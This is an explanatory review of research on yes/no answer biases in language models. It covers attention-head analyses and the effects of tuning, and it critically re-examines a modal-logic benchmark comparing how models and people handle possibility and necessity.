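Suppose a model answering Yes or No is right on 80% of the questions whose answer is No and 50% of those whose answer is Yes, a gap of 0.30. If the gap with spelled-out options is 0.06, the negative bias score is ½ × (0.30 − 0.06) = 0.12. The subtraction removes any tendency to reject claims that appears equally in both formats, so the score measures only the extra lean towards No that comes from having to say Yes or No.

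The negative bias score was highest for questions that the models could not answer. Across four models and seven datasets, 24 of the 28 scores for these questions were positive. The bias was weaker when a model had an answer, even a wrong one. Size did not explain the differences between models, since GPT-4o had a stronger negative bias than the much smaller Mistral.

Sorting the questions this way can't prove that missing knowledge causes the bias, because the unanswerable questions may differ from the rest in other ways. The next experiments are better evidence because the researchers changed the prompts. When they added a passage containing the relevant facts, the negative bias score fell and the difference between the three groups shrank. Some bias remained, particularly where the passage contradicted information the model already had or supplied facts it lacked.

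An "Unanswerable" option also reduced the score in most cases. On questions outside its knowledge, Qwen2.5 switched about 94% of its Nos to "Unanswerable", compared with 30% of its Yeses where Yes was right and 46% where No was right. GPT-4o switched 55% to 62% of its Nos and 34% to 44% of its Yeses. Many of the original Nos therefore seem to have meant something closer to "I don't know". But Qwen2.5 also switched about 60% of its correct Nos on questions within its knowledge, while GPT-4o switched only 7%.

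Asking the models to reason step by step had the opposite effect, raising the negative bias score in most cases. Reasoning consistently improved performance when the options were spelled out, but with Yes or No it helped little and sometimes made performance worse. Song and colleagues suggest that reasoning amplified a bias the models already had. Since the score is a difference between the two formats, it could also have risen because reasoning changed the answers to the spelled-out options.

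This result seems to conflict with Huang's finding that reasoning reduced the largest leans towards No. Huang tested newer models with built-in reasoning settings, on moral dilemmas rather than facts, and measured the lean by reversing the question. Any of these differences could explain the different results, so neither result supports a general rule about how reasoning affects the lean.

Missing knowledge also doesn't always lead to No. Qwen3 0.6B reasoned poorly but answered Yes to almost everything. Lack of knowledge may instead give more influence to whatever preference a model already has, just as the leans in Huang's experiment were largest on close dilemmas. In that case, something else has to explain why one model favours No and another favours Yes.

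### Attention heads that favour No

In *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment* (2024), Yu, Song and colleagues looked for the source of the preference inside four models. They turned problems from several reasoning tests into questions of the form "What is 1+1? Is the answer 2?" and told the models to answer Yes or No.

Most of the models answered Yes too rarely. When the proposed answer to a school maths problem was correct, Mistral 7B answered Yes only 16% of the time. Qwen2 7B answered Yes to 11% of the correct answers to logic problems from a law school admission test. Gemma 1.1 7B was an exception, at least in maths. It answered Yes to 84% of the correct answers to the school problems, but only 55% of its Yes answers were right.

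The researchers suspected that the models' preference for one answer came from their attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. At each token, a head gives weights to that token and the ones before it, and tokens with larger weights contribute more to what the head passes on. The prompt contained the words "Yes or No", so a head that gave more weight to "No" than to "Yes" might push the model towards answering No.

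To find such heads, Yu and colleagues defined a negative attention score. For each token after the instruction, they took the weights that the head gave to the words "Yes" and "No" in the prompt and calculated:

(weight of Yes + weight of No) × log(weight of No ÷ weight of Yes)

A head's score is the sum of the contributions from all these tokens. Suppose that at one token a head gives "No" a weight of 0.30 and "Yes" 0.10. With natural logarithms, that token contributes 0.40 × log(3) = 0.44. If the two weights were swapped, it would contribute −0.44. If the weights were 0.03 and 0.01, the ratio would be the same but the contribution would be only 0.04, because the head would give little weight to either word.

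Over 1,500 questions, the sum of all the heads' scores had a correlation of between 0.36 (Mistral) and 0.63 (Gemma) with the model's confidence in No. The 100 highest-scoring heads were also largely the same for each of three subjects, with an overlap of between 74% and 80%. These heads therefore seem to respond to the answer words in the instruction, whatever the question is about.

A correlation does not show that the heads cause the bias. A head could give "No" more weight because the model has already selected that answer. "No" also always came after "Yes" in the prompt, so some of these heads may favour the last option rather than the word "No", as Huang (2026) points out in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*.

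Yu and colleagues found stronger evidence by retraining high-scoring heads, after which all four models said Yes to more of the correct answers. Every training example had Yes as its answer, which could by itself make a model say Yes more often. But retraining randomly chosen heads worked less well, so the choice of heads made some difference.

Song and colleagues later used the attention score to study their own prompts. Adding relevant facts reduced both the score and the bias. Adding an "Unanswerable" option reduced both in Llama and Qwen but increased both in Mistral. The score and the bias moved in the same direction each time, which supports a link between them. However, the facts also made the prompts longer, which can draw attention away from the answer words.

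Even if certain heads push a model towards No, they are only part of the mechanism behind the bias. Yu and colleagues do not explain how the heads came to behave this way during training.

### Training text and later tuning

A model could learn to prefer one answer when it is first trained to predict words from a large body of text, if that answer follows questions more often than the other. *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* considers a similar explanation for people, who may say yes because they imitate the answers they hear or feel pressure to agree with the person asking.

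A 2021 study by Zhao and colleagues, cited by Hasan and colleagues, offers some indirect support for the idea that word frequency matters. It found that models choosing between labels were biased towards common words. The relevant frequency is how often Yes and No begin the answer to a question, because overall counts of "no" would include phrases such as "no longer". None of the experiments described here tested the explanation by training copies of one model on texts with different proportions of Yes and No answers, so it remains a conjecture.

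Companies then train the model further to turn it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example replies. In preference tuning, it learns to produce replies like those that people or other models rated more highly. Preference tuning could encourage Yes if raters prefer agreeable replies, and training a model to be cautious could encourage No. Hwang and colleagues mention tuning as a possible reason for the differences between model families, but they did not test it.

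A better test is to compare the same model before and after tuning. Tjuatja and colleagues found that models tuned on human preferences were less sensitive than untuned base models to the rewordings that bias people's answers. That counts against the idea that preference tuning always makes models more inclined to agree, although the questions were ambiguous and the models are now old.

Parikh compared versions of four open models from successive stages of training. The table shows the increase in Yes answers, in percentage points, when the user had already made a choice ("I've settled on Luna"). The third stage is direct preference optimization, a form of preference tuning, and the last is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good replies.

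| Model | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | +19 | +19 | +42 | +36 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −1 | +13 | +18 | +18 |
| Tulu 3 8B | +2 | +20 | +24 | +24 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | +17 | not tested | not tested | +31 |

All four final models agreed more with a stated choice than their base versions did. The training stage with the largest effect was preference tuning in OLMo 3.1 32B and supervised fine-tuning in the two smaller models. The base versions showed no clear difference between "right?" and "maybe?", but all four final versions agreed 10 to 28 points more after "maybe?" than after "right?".

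These results show that tuning changes how a model responds to a user's opinion, but not that it creates a bias towards Yes, because a constant tendency to say Yes would cancel out of these differences. The share of Yes answers to the neutral question at each stage would test for that tendency more directly.

Newer commercial models, unlike any of the open ones, agree less often when "right?" is added to a question. Compared with the neutral question about a single option, adding "right?" raised agreement by 4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo but lowered it by 28 in GPT-6.1 Sol. Parikh suggests that recent models may have had a training step that the open models lack. The newer models are also more capable, which could explain the drop instead, and their makers do not publish the intermediate versions needed to tell the two explanations apart.

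## Measuring the bias under possibility and necessity

Wang and Shi tested how models answer questions about what is possible or necessary, which the experiments with ordinary questions do not show. They compared plain, possible and necessary claims, using the same argument forms for all three. They presented the results in July 2025 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Vienna.

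### Twenty-four forms of argument

Each argument combines two statements, p and q. The first premise is either "p or q" or "if not p, then q", and the second premise affirms or denies one of the two statements. There are four valid forms, each with a matching fallacy that has the same first premise:

| First premise | Valid argument | Fallacy |
|---|---|---|
| p or q | not p, so q | q, so not p |
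| p or q | not q, so p | p, so not q |
| If not p, then q | not p, so q (modus ponens) | q, so not p (affirming the consequent) |
| If not p, then q | not q, so p (modus tollens) | p, so not q (denying the antecedent) |

The valid arguments with "or" are known as disjunctive syllogisms. All four fallacies are invalid because p and q can both be true. Suppose Jane is baking a cake and John is fixing a bike. If "or" allows both, the premises "Jane is baking a cake or John is fixing a bike" and "John is fixing a bike" are true, but the conclusion "Jane isn't baking a cake" is false.

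In standard logic, "p or q" and "if not p, then q" are equivalent, since each is false only when p and q are both false. Any argument with "if" can therefore be rewritten with "or" without changing its logic. If a model answers the two versions differently, the wording is the cause.

To change the modality, Wang and Shi put ◇ or □ in front of p and q wherever they appear. Three modalities, four argument forms and two kinds of argument (valid and fallacious) make 24 forms. The table shows the first row of the previous table in Wang and Shi's wording, but with different activities:

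| | Plain | Possibility (◇) | Necessity (□) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First premise | Jane is baking a cake or John is fixing a bike | It's possible that Jane is baking a cake or it's possible that John is fixing a bike | It's certain that Jane is baking a cake or it's certain that John is fixing a bike |
| Valid: second premise | Jane isn't baking a cake | It's impossible that Jane is baking a cake | It's uncertain whether Jane is baking a cake |
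| Valid: conclusion | John is fixing a bike | It's possible that John is fixing a bike | It's certain that John is fixing a bike |
| Fallacy: second premise | John is fixing a bike | It's possible that John is fixing a bike | It's certain that John is fixing a bike |
| Fallacy: conclusion | Jane isn't baking a cake | It's impossible that Jane is baking a cake | It's uncertain whether Jane is baking a cake |

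Only half of the necessity questions ask whether something is certain. The other half, the fallacies, ask whether we can infer that something is *uncertain*. Similarly, the possibility fallacies ask whether something is impossible. The phrase "uncertain whether" in the necessity fallacies is slightly stronger than the logical formula, which means "not certain that".

A program filled each form with 1,000 combinations of names and activities, for 24,000 questions in total. Wang and Shi put the activities in the present progressive ("is baking") to suggest imaginary events, so that factual knowledge and moral views would not affect the answers. They also made p and q independent. If p were "Jane is inside the house" and q were "Jane is out", the unstated common-sense premise that she cannot be both could make a fallacy look valid.

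Every prompt presents the two premises as statements to consider, followed by the question "Based on these statements, can we infer that...?" and then "Answer:". The prompts include no worked examples, because a model might copy the answers from them.

Wang and Shi used ten models with downloadable weights, so they could read the probabilities of Yes and No directly. The models were Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, three sizes of Llama 2, two sizes of Llama 3.1, Yi 34B, Phi-2 and Phi-3-mini. They date from 2023 and 2024 and are far less capable than current models.

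### The regression, term by term

The relative probability of Yes can depend on several features of a question at once. Adding "it's certain that" changes the modality, for example, but it also makes the sentence less natural, which could affect the answer too. To estimate these effects separately, Wang and Shi used a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates effects shared by all the language models while letting each one have its own baseline:

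relative probability of Yes ~ Modality + ArgForm + Perplexity + (1 + Perplexity | LLM)

The symbol ~ means "depends on". The terms are:

- Modality: how much the relative probability of Yes changes when a claim is plain, possible or necessary.
- ArgForm: how much it changes with the argument form.
- Perplexity: how much it changes as the text becomes more surprising.
- (1 | LLM): a separate baseline for each language model, because some favour Yes more than others on every kind of question.
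- (Perplexity | LLM): a separate perplexity effect for each language model, because surprising text may affect some more than others.

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens, it is:

perplexity = exp(−(1 ÷ N) × the sum of log p(token, given all earlier tokens))

Suppose a model gives the two tokens in a text probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02. The formula gives a perplexity of 10, the same as if the model had ten equally likely options at each step. Measured with Mistral 7B, Wang and Shi's questions had an average perplexity of 9.82. An earlier set of logic questions, by Wan and colleagues, averaged 25.44, so the new questions were closer to ordinary text.

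Wang and Shi included perplexity because earlier research had found that models perform better on text to which they assign higher probability. The link was weak in their study, with a correlation of −0.09 between perplexity and soft accuracy on valid arguments.

They also repeated the experiment with invented words, as in "Neva is balaring a montery", which raised the perplexity from about 10 to about 30. The differences between the logical forms mostly remained, so the models were probably not relying on what they had learned about activities such as reading or watching a show.

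The regression has no term that lets the effect of modality vary between the ten language models, so it estimates a single shift for necessity. If the true shifts differ, the estimate is still a reasonable average, but its confidence interval is probably too narrow. With 24,000 questions, even a small difference can look very certain, but there are only ten models to generalise from.

Wang and Shi report the results as estimated marginal means. According to R Documentation's *emmeans-package*, these are averages of the regression's predictions over a grid with one cell for each combination of factors. In their regression for valid arguments, Wang and Shi grouped the two forms with "or" together, so the grid has three modalities and three kinds of argument. For plain claims, their published means imply predictions of about 0.61 for arguments with "or", 0.66 for modus ponens and 0.38 for modus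 tollens. The marginal mean for plain claims is the average of these, 0.55. Each kind counts equally, even though arguments with "or" make up half of the questions.

### Yes on plain claims, No on necessity

Wang and Shi fitted two regressions with the same terms. The first predicts soft accuracy on valid arguments, and the second predicts the relative probability of Yes. The table gives the marginal means:

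| Modality | Soft accuracy, valid arguments | Relative probability of Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Possibility | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Necessity | 0.27 | 0.25 |

If Yes is right half the time, an unbiased model should average 0.50 in the last column. The models therefore had an affirmation bias of 8 percentage points on plain claims and 4 points on possibility, but a rejection bias of 25 points on necessity. Wang and Shi report a difference of "around 0.03" between plain claims and possibility, which is consistent with the 4-point difference here because the means are rounded.

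Wang and Shi do not state whether the second regression included the fallacies, but it almost certainly did. On a valid argument, soft accuracy is the same as the relative probability of Yes, so the two regressions would have given identical results if both had used only valid arguments, and their results differ. If the second regression had left out the fallacies, 0.58 would be far too low rather than slightly too high, because the right answer on a valid argument is always Yes.

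If the last column covers equal numbers of valid arguments and fallacies, each mean in it should be roughly halfway between the means for those two groups, so we can also estimate how the models answered the fallacies. For plain claims, the mean is 0.55 for valid arguments and 0.58 overall, which implies a mean of about 0.61 for fallacies. The same calculation gives about 0.47 for possibility and 0.23 for necessity. These estimates are rough because the published means are rounded and both regressions adjust for perplexity.

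On plain claims, the models seem to have answered Yes slightly more often to fallacies than to valid arguments. They had an affirmation bias but barely distinguished the two kinds of argument. Valid arguments got clearly more Yes answers than fallacies only under possibility.

The first regression cannot separate poor reasoning from bias. A model that does not understand necessity will score badly on valid arguments, but so will one that understands it and avoids saying Yes. Wang and Shi accept that a tendency to say No explains part of the low score for necessity. The differences between argument forms are ambiguous in the same way. The marginal means were 0.59 for modus ponens, 0.54 for arguments with "or" and 0.31 for modus tollens, which could mean that modus tollens is harder or that it makes models more inclined to say No.

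The first regression also leaves much unexplained. Modality, argument form and perplexity accounted for 34% of the variation in soft accuracy on valid arguments. Allowing for differences between language models raised this to 54%.

### Whether the models favour Yes overall

Wang and Shi also published each model's soft accuracy on valid arguments and on fallacies, which is enough to calculate its average relative probability of Yes. The accuracy on fallacies is an average for No, so we subtract it from 1 to get the figure for Yes. Half of the questions are of each kind, so the overall average is:

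average relative probability of Yes = (valid accuracy + 1 − fallacy accuracy) ÷ 2

Wang and Shi do not report this number. Calculated from their table, it is about 0.62 for Phi-2, 0.33 for Yi 34B and 0.48 for the ten models together. Phi-2 leaned towards Yes and was about 24 points more accurate on valid arguments than on fallacies, while Yi 34B leaned towards No and was about 34 points less accurate on valid arguments.

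The overall average of 0.48 is slightly below one half, so this experiment does not support the idea that language models generally favour Yes. The models leaned slightly towards Yes on plain claims and possibility, but their lean towards No on necessity more than cancelled this out. The differences between models were also much larger than the difference between plain claims and possibility.

The overall figure also depends on the mix of questions. Based on the marginal means, a test split evenly between plain and possibility questions would average 0.56, a modest affirmation bias. If about a fifth of the questions were about necessity, the average would be 0.50 and the bias would seem to disappear. In Wang and Shi's dataset, a third of the questions are about necessity.

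### Inferring certainty from one premise

A simpler test used a single premise, such as "Jane is watching a show." Wang and Shi asked whether we can infer that Jane is watching a show, that it's possible that she is, or that it's certain that she is. They asked each version with 1,000 combinations of names and activities. They always counted Yes as the right answer, although No is defensible for the certainty question because a plain statement is weaker than a claim of certainty.

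Since Yes always counted as right, a model's accuracy is also its lean towards Yes:

| Model | Plain | Possible | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.885 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.957 | 0.987 | 0.540 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.768 | 0.920 | 0.013 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.368 | 0.829 | 0.004 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.511 | 0.834 | 0.051 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.398 | 0.783 | 0.225 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.674 | 0.794 | 0.384 |
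| Yi 34B | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.382 |
| Phi-2 | 0.814 | 0.892 | 0.226 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.925 |

All ten models gave Yes the highest score for possibility and the lowest for certainty. The average scores were 0.90 for possibility, 0.74 for plain claims and 0.36 for certainty. A regression similar to the earlier ones gave almost the same differences, with plain claims 0.171 below possibility and 0.371 above certainty.

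The size of the drop varied widely between models. From the plain to the certain version, the score fell by 0.07 in Phi-3-mini and by 0.76 in Llama 2 7B. Wang and Shi's regressions use a single necessity effect for all models, which hides this variation. The finding that the score drops is well supported, at least for these models, but the average drop gives little information about any one of them.

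In the plain version, the conclusion just repeats the premise, but Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B gave No a higher probability than Yes on average. The argument is unlikely to have been too hard for them. They may have had a bias towards No, or the word "infer" may have made Yes less likely, since people seldom describe repeating a statement as inferring it.

Yi 34B leaned heavily towards No on the 24 argument forms, with an average of 0.33, but here it gave Yes 0.960 and 0.999 on the plain and possible versions. It therefore doesn't lean towards No on every question. The lean may appear mainly when the right answer is less obvious, as the biases in Huang's moral dilemmas did.

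### People answering the same questions

Wang and Shi also collected 710 responses from adults fluent in English, recruited through the recruitment service Prolific. The participants read two statements and answered the question by pressing F or J. F meant Yes for half of them and No for the other half, so a preference for one hand could not be mistaken for a preference for one answer.

The analysis was again a mixed-effects model, but this time it predicted whether a response was correct. The terms were modality, argument form and response time, with a separate baseline and response-time effect for each participant. Only argument form had a significant effect. The marginal means for accuracy were:

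| Modality | Accuracy | Argument form | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.83 | Arguments with "or" | 0.73 |
| Possibility | 0.82 | Modus ponens | 0.94 |
| Necessity | 0.76 | Modus tollens | 0.65 |

People and models were both best at modus ponens and worst at modus tollens. But people showed no clear equivalent of the models' sharp drop under necessity. Wang and Shi conclude that people showed no sign of the models' rejection bias.

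The human sample is too small to rule out a weaker version of the models' drop under necessity. People's accuracy was 7 points lower on necessity than on plain claims, and the margin of error on that difference would be about 7 points even if the responses were all independent and spread evenly over the three modalities. The models' accuracy on valid arguments fell 28 points, from 0.55 to 0.27, and a human effect of that size would probably have been visible. The experiment therefore shows that necessity affected people less than it affected the models, but not that people were unaffected.

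Accuracy measures a bias towards No only if the analysis excludes fallacies. On a balanced set, a model that answers No more often gets fewer valid arguments right but more fallacies right, so the two effects can cancel out. Wang and Shi's analysis lists only valid argument forms, which suggests that it excluded the fallacies.

Wang and Shi found no such bias in people, so they suggest that it comes from the models' architecture or training, such as training on human preferences. They did not test either explanation. A first test could compare the necessity effect in the same model before and after preference tuning.

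### Newer models on modal logic

More recent models also struggle with possibility and necessity when they have to answer immediately. *Same Formulas, Different Semantics* (Andrieu and Sileo, 2026) tested five of them on questions whose answers depend on which worlds count as possible. In formal modal logic, the worlds that count as possible from a given world are called its accessible worlds, and they can differ from one world to another.

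An inference can be valid under one rule about accessibility and invalid under another. Suppose an alarm is sounding in the current world. If accessibility always works in both directions, the current world is accessible from every world that is accessible from it. We can then infer that each of those worlds has an accessible world in which the alarm is sounding. Without that rule, the current world may not be accessible from some of them, and the inference can fail.

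Andrieu and Sileo built 160 pairs of questions. The two questions in each pair had the same premise and conclusion but different rules, so the right answer was Yes to one and No to the other. A model had to answer both correctly to get credit for the pair. A model that always gave the same answer would score 0%, and random guessing would score 25% on average. Yes was the right answer under each rule as often as No, so a model that always answered Yes under one rule and No under the other, ignoring the rest of the question, would score 50%.

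Without reasoning first, the models scored as follows:

| Model | Pairs correct |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.0% |

Sonnet 5's score would have been higher if more of its answers had been in the required format. Both answers were readable in only 72.5% of its pairs, and it got 89.7% of those right.

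The low scores came largely from models giving the same answer under both rules. A strong bias towards Yes or No would cause this, but so would applying one familiar version of modal logic to every question. The pair scores cannot separate these explanations or show which answer the models gave more often.

With the same prompts, DeepSeek V4 Flash went from 4.4% to 88.1% when it reasoned before answering. Wang and Shi measured immediate answers from much older models, so their figures are a poor guide to how a current model would answer after reasoning. The direction of the bias may also differ, since Hasan and colleagues found that newer models lean in both directions on questions about probability. Neither of the newer experiments repeated the comparison between plain, possible and necessary claims with matched arguments.

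## Checking whether the necessity result is a bias

On questions about necessity, the ten models Wang and Shi tested gave Yes an average relative probability of 0.25, although Yes was marked as the correct answer to half of them. This is a rejection bias only if the marked answers are right. Even then, the models may have been wary of strong claims, or found the questions hard, without preferring the word No. The checks below use only the published questions and tables, and several figures are estimates calculated from averages.

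### "Uncertain whether" does not mean "not certain that"

In Wang and Shi's formulas, the opposite of "it's certain that p" is ¬□p, "it's not certain that p". Their English questions instead use "it's uncertain whether p", which means neither p nor its negation is certain. If someone knows that Jane is not watching a show, "it's not certain that Jane is watching a show" is true, but "it's uncertain whether Jane is watching a show" is false.

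This difference makes one of the four "valid" necessity arguments invalid. In slightly simplified wording, the necessity version of modus tollens is:

1. If it's uncertain whether Jane is watching a show, John is certainly reading a book.
2. It's uncertain whether John is reading a book.
3. So it's certain that Jane is watching a show.

The premises imply only that it is settled whether Jane is watching a show, and it could be settled because she is certainly not watching. Suppose Jane's parents make sure John is reading whenever they don't know whether she is watching a show. Tonight they know she isn't watching, so they have left John alone, and he may or may not be reading. Both premises are true and the conclusion is false.

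The argument is valid with "not certain that", and the same evening is no longer a counterexample. It is not certain that Jane is watching, so the first premise would be true only if it were certain that John is reading. That isn't certain either, so the first premise is false.

The marked answers for the other seven necessity forms stay the same. Yes is then correct for three of the eight forms, or 37.5% of the questions. This reduces the models' shortfall from 25 percentage points to about 12.5.

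The faulty form can't explain the whole drop on valid arguments. Modus tollens makes up a quarter of them, and the regression's estimate for its plain version was only about 0.38. Even if the models had never answered Yes to its necessity version, the average would have fallen by only about 0.1, but it fell by 0.28.

The valid arguments with "or" have a less clear-cut problem. Their first premise joins a claim about Jane and a claim about John with "or", and puts "it's certain that" before each. Taken literally, the premise means that at least one of the claims is certain. But a reader could easily take it to mean that it's certain that one or the other is true, even if it's unclear which. On that reading, uncertainty about Jane doesn't make the claim about John certain, so the conclusion does not follow.

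If a model read the premise this way, Yes would be right for only one of the eight forms, modus ponens. An average of 0.25 would then show a lean towards Yes. The repeated "it's certain that" should discourage this reading, and people seem to have mostly avoided it, since their accuracy on valid necessity arguments was 0.76. It is unknown whether the models did.

### Two models that accepted claims of certainty

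Wang and Shi also scored the written answers of OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 2,000 randomly chosen questions. OpenAI's model made no mistakes on plain or possibility questions, so all its errors were on necessity. If the sample contained equal numbers of each modality, its accuracy on each argument form shows where they were:

| Necessity questions | Conclusion | o1's share of Yes |
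|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | Certain | 100% |
| Valid arguments with "or" | Certain | 69% |
| Modus tollens | Certain | 33% |
| Fallacies with "or" | Uncertain | 24% |
| Fallacies with "if" | Uncertain | 0% |

Overall, o1 answered Yes to about 40% of the necessity questions, close to the 37.5% for which Yes is correct as the questions are worded. It accepted every claim of certainty that followed by modus ponens. It differed most from the marked answers on modus tollens, where No is the better answer.

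Gemini, by contrast, leaned toward answering Yes. It accepted every valid argument with "or" and every modus ponens argument at all three modalities, and its accuracy on modus tollens was 92%. It must therefore have accepted at least 94% of the valid necessity arguments. Its overall accuracy on necessity was 75%, so it must also have accepted between 44% and 50% of the fallacies.

Each form had only about 80 questions, but a model that accepts nearly every valid argument for certainty has no strong tendency to reject claims of certainty. So not all the models in the study leaned towards No.

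### When a plain fact is not a certainty

The test with one premise has its own problem, because Wang and Shi counted Yes as right even when the conclusion was that a plain fact is certain. They cited a rule of modal logic called necessitation, but that rule only lets a logician put □ in front of a statement that logic alone guarantees, such as "Jane is watching a show or she isn't", so it does not make an ordinary fact necessary.

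In a model with two possible worlds, Jane can be watching a show in the current world but not in the other one. "Jane is watching a show" is then true in the current world, and "It's certain that Jane is watching a show" is false there. Andrieu and Sileo define what follows by evaluating the premises and the conclusion at the current world, so under their definition the first sentence doesn't entail the second, and the right answer is No.

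Yes is also a defensible answer, because the question begins "Based on these statements", and someone who accepts the statement as information has no reason to consider worlds in which Jane isn't watching. The average score of 0.36 may therefore reflect how the models interpreted the question, so the test is poor evidence of a rejection bias.

### Accepting weak claims and rejecting strong ones

A model could ignore the premises and accept only weak conclusions. A conclusion is weaker when more states of knowledge would make it true. The three possible states are that p is certain, that its negation is certain, and that neither is certain.

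| Conclusion | p is certain | Open | Not-p is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| It's possible that p | true | true | false |
| It's impossible that p | false | false | true |
| It's certain that p | true | false | false |
| It's not certain that p | false | true | true |
| It's uncertain whether p | false | true | false |

If the questions had used "not certain that", as the formulas do, a model that accepts only weak conclusions would get all the possibility questions right and all the necessity questions wrong. It would say Yes to "possible" and "not certain", and No to "impossible" and "certain". In Wang and Shi's design, the valid possibility arguments end in "possible" and the fallacies in "impossible", while the valid necessity arguments end in "certain" and the fallacies in "not certain".

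The ten models' scores follow this order. Their average soft accuracy across valid arguments and fallacies was 0.75 on possibility, 0.55 on plain claims and 0.46 on necessity, and every model did best on possibility. These figures also show that Yes was about 51 percentage points more probable on valid arguments than on fallacies under possibility, 9 points more probable on plain claims, and 9 points less probable under necessity. These direct averages are a better guide than the earlier estimates from the regression means, which adjust for perplexity and made the gap under possibility look much smaller.

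However, such a model would say Yes to half of the necessity questions, because it would accept all the fallacies. The ten models said Yes to a quarter of them on average. With this wording, a preference for weak claims explains the order of the accuracies but not the overall lean towards No.

The actual wording, "uncertain whether", changes the prediction because it is true in only one of the three states, just like "certain" and "impossible". A model that accepted only claims that are true in most states would answer Yes to 0% of necessity conclusions and 50% of possibility conclusions. The ten models averaged 25% and 54%. A tendency to reject strong claims could therefore make a model answer No more often under necessity, even if it had no preference for the word No. It is not known whether the models treated "uncertain whether" as a strong claim.

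The way people interpret "or" may be another reason for the high accuracy on possibility. Johnson-Laird and Ragni (2024), in *Reasoning about possibilities*, hold that people correctly infer from "She left or hid" both that it's possible that she left and that it's possible that she hid. Standard modal logic does not allow this inference, since the sentence is also true if she left and could not have hidden. Someone who reads "It's possible that p or it's possible that q" this way takes both p and q to be possible. The fallacy's conclusion that one of them is impossible then contradicts the first premise, so it is easy to reject.

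Language models may not share that reading. Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 29 models, including versions of six that Wang and Shi used. Many did not infer "John might clean his room and he might go to the lecture" from the same sentence with "or" in place of "and".

### From "might" to "certain"

Hasan and colleagues tested conclusions of several strengths, which allows another check. For each inference, they calculated how far each model leaned towards Yes or No across the affirmative and negated questions combined. On the valid inference from "probably" to "might", 28 of the 29 models leaned towards Yes. On the fallacy from "might" to "probably", 12 leaned towards Yes and 17 towards No. Hasan and colleagues conclude that the second inference didn't push the models towards the same answer, so each followed its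 own bias.

The first figure partly reflects correct reasoning. A model that recognised the inference as valid but overlooked the negation in "Is it false that...?" would say Yes to both questions and so appear biased towards Yes. After a fallacy, the same mistake would produce two Nos. The affirmative questions alone avoid this problem. Their results, calculated from the published accuracy for each inference and its drop under negation, are approximately:

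| Premise | Conclusion | Right answer | Share of Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably | Might | Yes | 95% |
| Must | Probably | Yes | 72% |
| Might | Probably | No | 50% |
| Probably | Certain | No | 15% |

The middle rows have the same conclusion, so the 22-point difference between them must come from the premise. The strength of the conclusion also seems to have mattered. Among the valid inferences, the models accepted "might" more often than "probably", and among the fallacies they accepted "probably" more often than "certain".

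The last row can't show a rejection bias, because No is the right answer. Testing whether these models wrongly reject certainty would require an inference that validly ends in "certain", and the benchmark has none.

### Whether necessity is harder

Necessity could also be harder to establish than possibility. In the mental-model theory of reasoning, people imagine the situations that the premises allow and check the conclusion against them. One situation where the conclusion holds is enough to show that it is possible, and one where it fails is enough to show that it is not necessary. Showing that a conclusion is necessary or impossible requires checking every situation.

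Johnson-Laird and Bell (1997), in *A Model Theory of Modal Reasoning*, tested this prediction with two groups of 20 students. The first group looked at maps and answered questions such as whether it was possible, or necessary, to pass a hotel on the way from the church to the bank. For possibility, correct Yes answers took 5.1 seconds on average and correct No answers took 10.1. For necessity, Yes took 9.3 seconds and No took 8.3. All 20 students in this group followed the predicted pattern.

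The second group reasoned from sentences about a basketball game with exactly two players. In one problem, Betsy is in if Allan is in, and David is out if Carla is in. The possible pairs are then Betsy with Allan, Betsy with Carla, and Betsy with David. To see that Betsy can be in the game, a student needs to find only one of these pairs, but to see that she must be in it, the student has to consider all three. Other problems had No as the right answer. The last row of the table is calculated from the other two:

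| | Can the player be in? | Must the player be in? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when Yes was right | 91% | 71% |
| Accuracy when No was right | 65% | 81% |
| Overall share of Yes | 63% | 45% |

So these students leaned towards Yes on possibility and slightly towards No on necessity, even though their overall accuracy was almost the same on both (78% and 76%). The models show the same pattern more strongly. Wang and Shi found no clear sign of it in their own participants, who tended to say Yes too often. For example, those participants were right on only 22.5% of the fallacies that affirm the consequent. If each argument form was equally common, they answered Yes to about 64% of all the questions.

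The basketball premises state facts, and only the question mentions what can or must happen. Evans, Handley and colleagues also studied how people draw conclusions about possibilities from factual premises in *Reasoning about necessity and possibility* (1999), according to Quelhas, Rasga and Johnson-Laird (2024). In Wang and Shi's questions, by contrast, the premises already contain "certain". A reasoner can treat "it's certain that John is reading a book" as a single unit and apply the same steps as in the plain version, without comparing possible worlds. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect those questions to be much harder than plain ones.

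An experiment without Yes or No answers also counts against the idea that necessity is generally harder for models. In *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models* (Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen, 2025), eight open models completed short stories by choosing between words like *must* and words like *may*. For example, a toy is hidden in a red, green or blue box. If the story rules out red and green, the toy *must* be in the blue box, and if it rules out only red, the toy *may* be there. The models were more accurate when the right word expressed necessity, in both generations of both model families tested.

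A preference for *must* could explain some of that result. Qwen2 7B was right 51.2% of the time but got both versions of a story right in only 2.4% of pairs, which means it chose the same kind of word nearly every time. The larger models did much better, with Qwen2.5 72B getting both versions right in 90.7% of pairs. Neither result suggests a general reluctance to say that something must be so.

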